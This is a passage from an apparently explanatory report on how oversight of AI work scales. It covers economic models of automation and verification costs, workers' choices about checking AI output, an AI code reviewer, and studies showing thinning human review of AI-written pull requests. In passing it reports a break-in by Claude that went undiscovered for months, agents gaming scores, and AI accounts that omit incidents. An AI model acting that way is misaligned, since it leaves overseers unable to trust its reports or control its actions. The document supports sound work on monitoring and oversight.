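| Highest false-alarm rate at which they can review every flag | 29% | 0.3% | 0.003% |

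For the smallest record, 250 hours is enough for a good random search. For the middle one, people can review every flag and still have time for about 1,900 other checks. For the largest, with 100 million actions, they can review only 3% of the flags. Even if the AI reader flagged nine of the ten omissions, a random 3% of its flags would have only a 24% chance of including at least one of them.

To keep human time constant, the false-alarm rate has to fall about as fast as the number of actions rises. A company could do this by making the reader less sensitive, but the reader would then probably miss more incidents. The company could measure how many more by planting known incidents.

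### Why companies may leave work unchecked

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work falls faster than the cost of verifying it, so companies will use more and more AI output that nobody has checked. They rank tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each one two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

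Here K is computing power and accumulated knowledge, w is the checker's wage, t is the time it takes to discover a mistake in the task, and S is the checker's experience. A company automates a task when the first cost is below the wage. It can afford to verify the task when the second cost is below a set budget.

More computing lowers the cost of having agents do tasks, but not the cost of having people verify them. Suppose agents can cheaply do half of all tasks and people can afford to verify 40%. If computing (K) doubles, agents can cheaply do every task, but people can still afford to verify only 40%. The share of tasks that agents can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify rises from at least 10% to 60%.

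Catalini and colleagues also expect verification to become more expensive. Doing routine tasks gives people the experience they need to check work, and agents take over those tasks first. In their model, halving the time people spend on practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verifying each task.

Companies still have a reason to use unchecked work if others bear part of the damage. A company that bears a fifth of the damage will stop paying for checks when another £1 of checking would prevent £5 of total damage.

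Catalini and colleagues work out what follows from these assumptions but don't test them. They take the wage, the budget and the growth of computing as given, and they don't estimate the two cost curves from data. The prediction about lost experience also depends on how fast wages rise relative to skill. In an extension of the model, experts' wages rise faster than their skill, so losing experience would lower the cost of verification.

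The time t captures the difference between false claims and omissions fairly well. A checker can expose a false claim by looking up the action it cites, so t is a few minutes. An omitted incident may stay hidden until somebody notices the harm. Anthropic, for example, took about three months to discover the break-in by Claude.

Catalini and colleagues conclude that verification can't grow as fast as the number of agents, which makes rationing and sampling inevitable. The first table supports this for finding a fixed number of omissions. But for bounding a rate, a sample of fixed size gives the same assurance however large the system is, so rationing checks doesn't reduce assurance as the system grows.

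The model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) only partly supports the claim that companies check too little. Owners choose how much AI capacity to install and how much to spend on verification, which discourages agents from chasing a score instead of doing useful work. If capacity is fixed and no risk is common to all firms, owners may even buy slightly too much verification. But society would still gain if they moved a little of their spending from capacity to verification, because in this model they run too many agents for the amount of checking they do.

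### How much one worker chooses to check

The decision to check often falls to an employee whose interests differ from the company's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a rational worker who chooses d, the probability of giving a task to an AI, and s, the effort spent checking the result. The chance of success is

(1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

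where p_w and p_a are the success rates of the worker and the AI, and φ(s) is the chance that checking reveals an AI error, which the worker then tries to correct. The worker weighs success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing the task.

Their main result is that workers fall into three groups: some do the task themselves, some delegate it without checking, and some delegate it and check. A worker's payoff changes linearly with how often they delegate, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. A small change in ability can therefore change behaviour abruptly.

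In the paper's illustrative example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. If doing the task takes 2.5 units of effort, the worker's payoff is 2.0 for doing it and 3.1 for delegating it to the AI without checking. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore delegate and not check. The employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and also loses 30% of the worker's effort. Its payoff falls from 6.75 when the worker does the task to 4.9 when the worker delegates without checking.

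Being better at checking can also lower the success rate. If the task takes only 1 unit of effort, a worker who is poor at checking does it without the AI. A slightly better checker uses the AI and checks its work at about 75% of the maximum effort. That catches only about 35% of the AI's errors, so the success rate drops from 75% to 74%.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model with data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. On 38 cases, the clinician got every finding right 44.7% of the time when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, but spent about a third less time per case with the help. This matches the theory's prediction for a weak checker, though data from one clinician can't confirm the theory.

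In an extension, a limit on the worker's time can rule out thorough checking, so as a system grows, a reviewer with twice as many accounts may stop checking most of them rather than check each one half as thoroughly. Rewarding observable checks makes more workers check. For example, a company could reward reviewers for opening the actions that an account cites.

### If AI makes checking cheaper too

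The opposing argument is that AI lowers the cost of checking as well as of doing the work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes an AI code reviewer at OpenAI. Writing a correct change to a program can require a long search, but finding a fault in a change may take only a few targeted tests. The reviewer caught a large share of the serious issues that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code.

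By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code.

The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on how many of the issues the reviewer finds. The test contained only issues found by an earlier AI reviewer and confirmed by people, so it can't show how many issues both reviewers miss. Trębacz and colleagues chose to let the reviewer find fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. With a smaller token budget, the reviewer's performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

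Cheaper AI checking would reduce the hours for reviewing flags more than any other hours in the first table. Suppose a second AI removed 99% of the false alarms among the 100 million actions and kept 95% of the real flags. People would then need about 90 hours instead of 8,300. AI could also shorten vouching and drill-down by looking up the cited actions and leaving only doubtful cases to people. But AI labels save little human time on the 1% bound when incidents are rare.

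A random search still takes 2.2 million hours if people do the reading. A company can avoid that search by relying on the AI reader, but then it has to know how many incidents the reader misses. Catalini and colleagues include cheap AI checking in their model and warn that it creates false confidence when the two AIs miss the same things. They assume these shared errors have a large effect, but in the earlier example based on measured correlations, a second AI still found four of the ten omissions.

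*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) distinguishes verification that is expensive only because nobody has invested in tools for it from verification that is expensive for other reasons. Better tools should solve the first problem. Searching for a known kind of incident is an example, but deciding what an account should have mentioned probably isn't, because someone first has to define what matters.

### Reviewers with twice as much to read

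Code review shows how people respond when AI increases the amount they have to check. Developers submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it *merges* (becomes part of the program).

In June 2025, the technology chief of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

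| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed at least as much in total as before. If the starting percentages apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

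Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Multiplying these changes suggests that comments per contributor stayed about the same or rose slightly, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of code. In both studies, people seem to have spread a fairly fixed amount of attention over more work.

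Human review was least common in the accounts with the highest output. Among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from about 50% to below 30%. When Bodkin and colleagues counted only projects that were active throughout, the share fell to about 40%.

Other studies of open-source code also find little visible review. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI had no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests in popular projects, though someone may have read them without commenting.

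The human reviews that remain may also depend on AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers had used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. A reviewer who reads only the AI's explanation of a change is relying on an AI account, and could miss whatever it leaves out.

### What merge and revert rates can show

Despite thinner review at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as *reverts*, stayed flat or fell slightly. The merge rate fell only a little. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is reasonable evidence that code quality did not suddenly collapse.

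It is much weaker evidence of the quality of the checking. A high merge rate could mean that the code was good or that reviewers approved it without reading it. A flat revert rate could also mean that AI wrote better code while reviewers caught fewer of its faults. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so the revert rate misses hidden faults. He and colleagues warn that both rates miss defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain.

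Suppose 1,000 pull requests contain 20 serious faults. If reviewers catch half of them, 10 get through, and if they catch only a quarter, 15 do. If one in five of the missed faults is later found and reverted, the company sees two reverts in the first case and three in the second. The number of hidden faults rises from eight to 12, but one extra revert in 1,000 pull requests would be very hard to notice.
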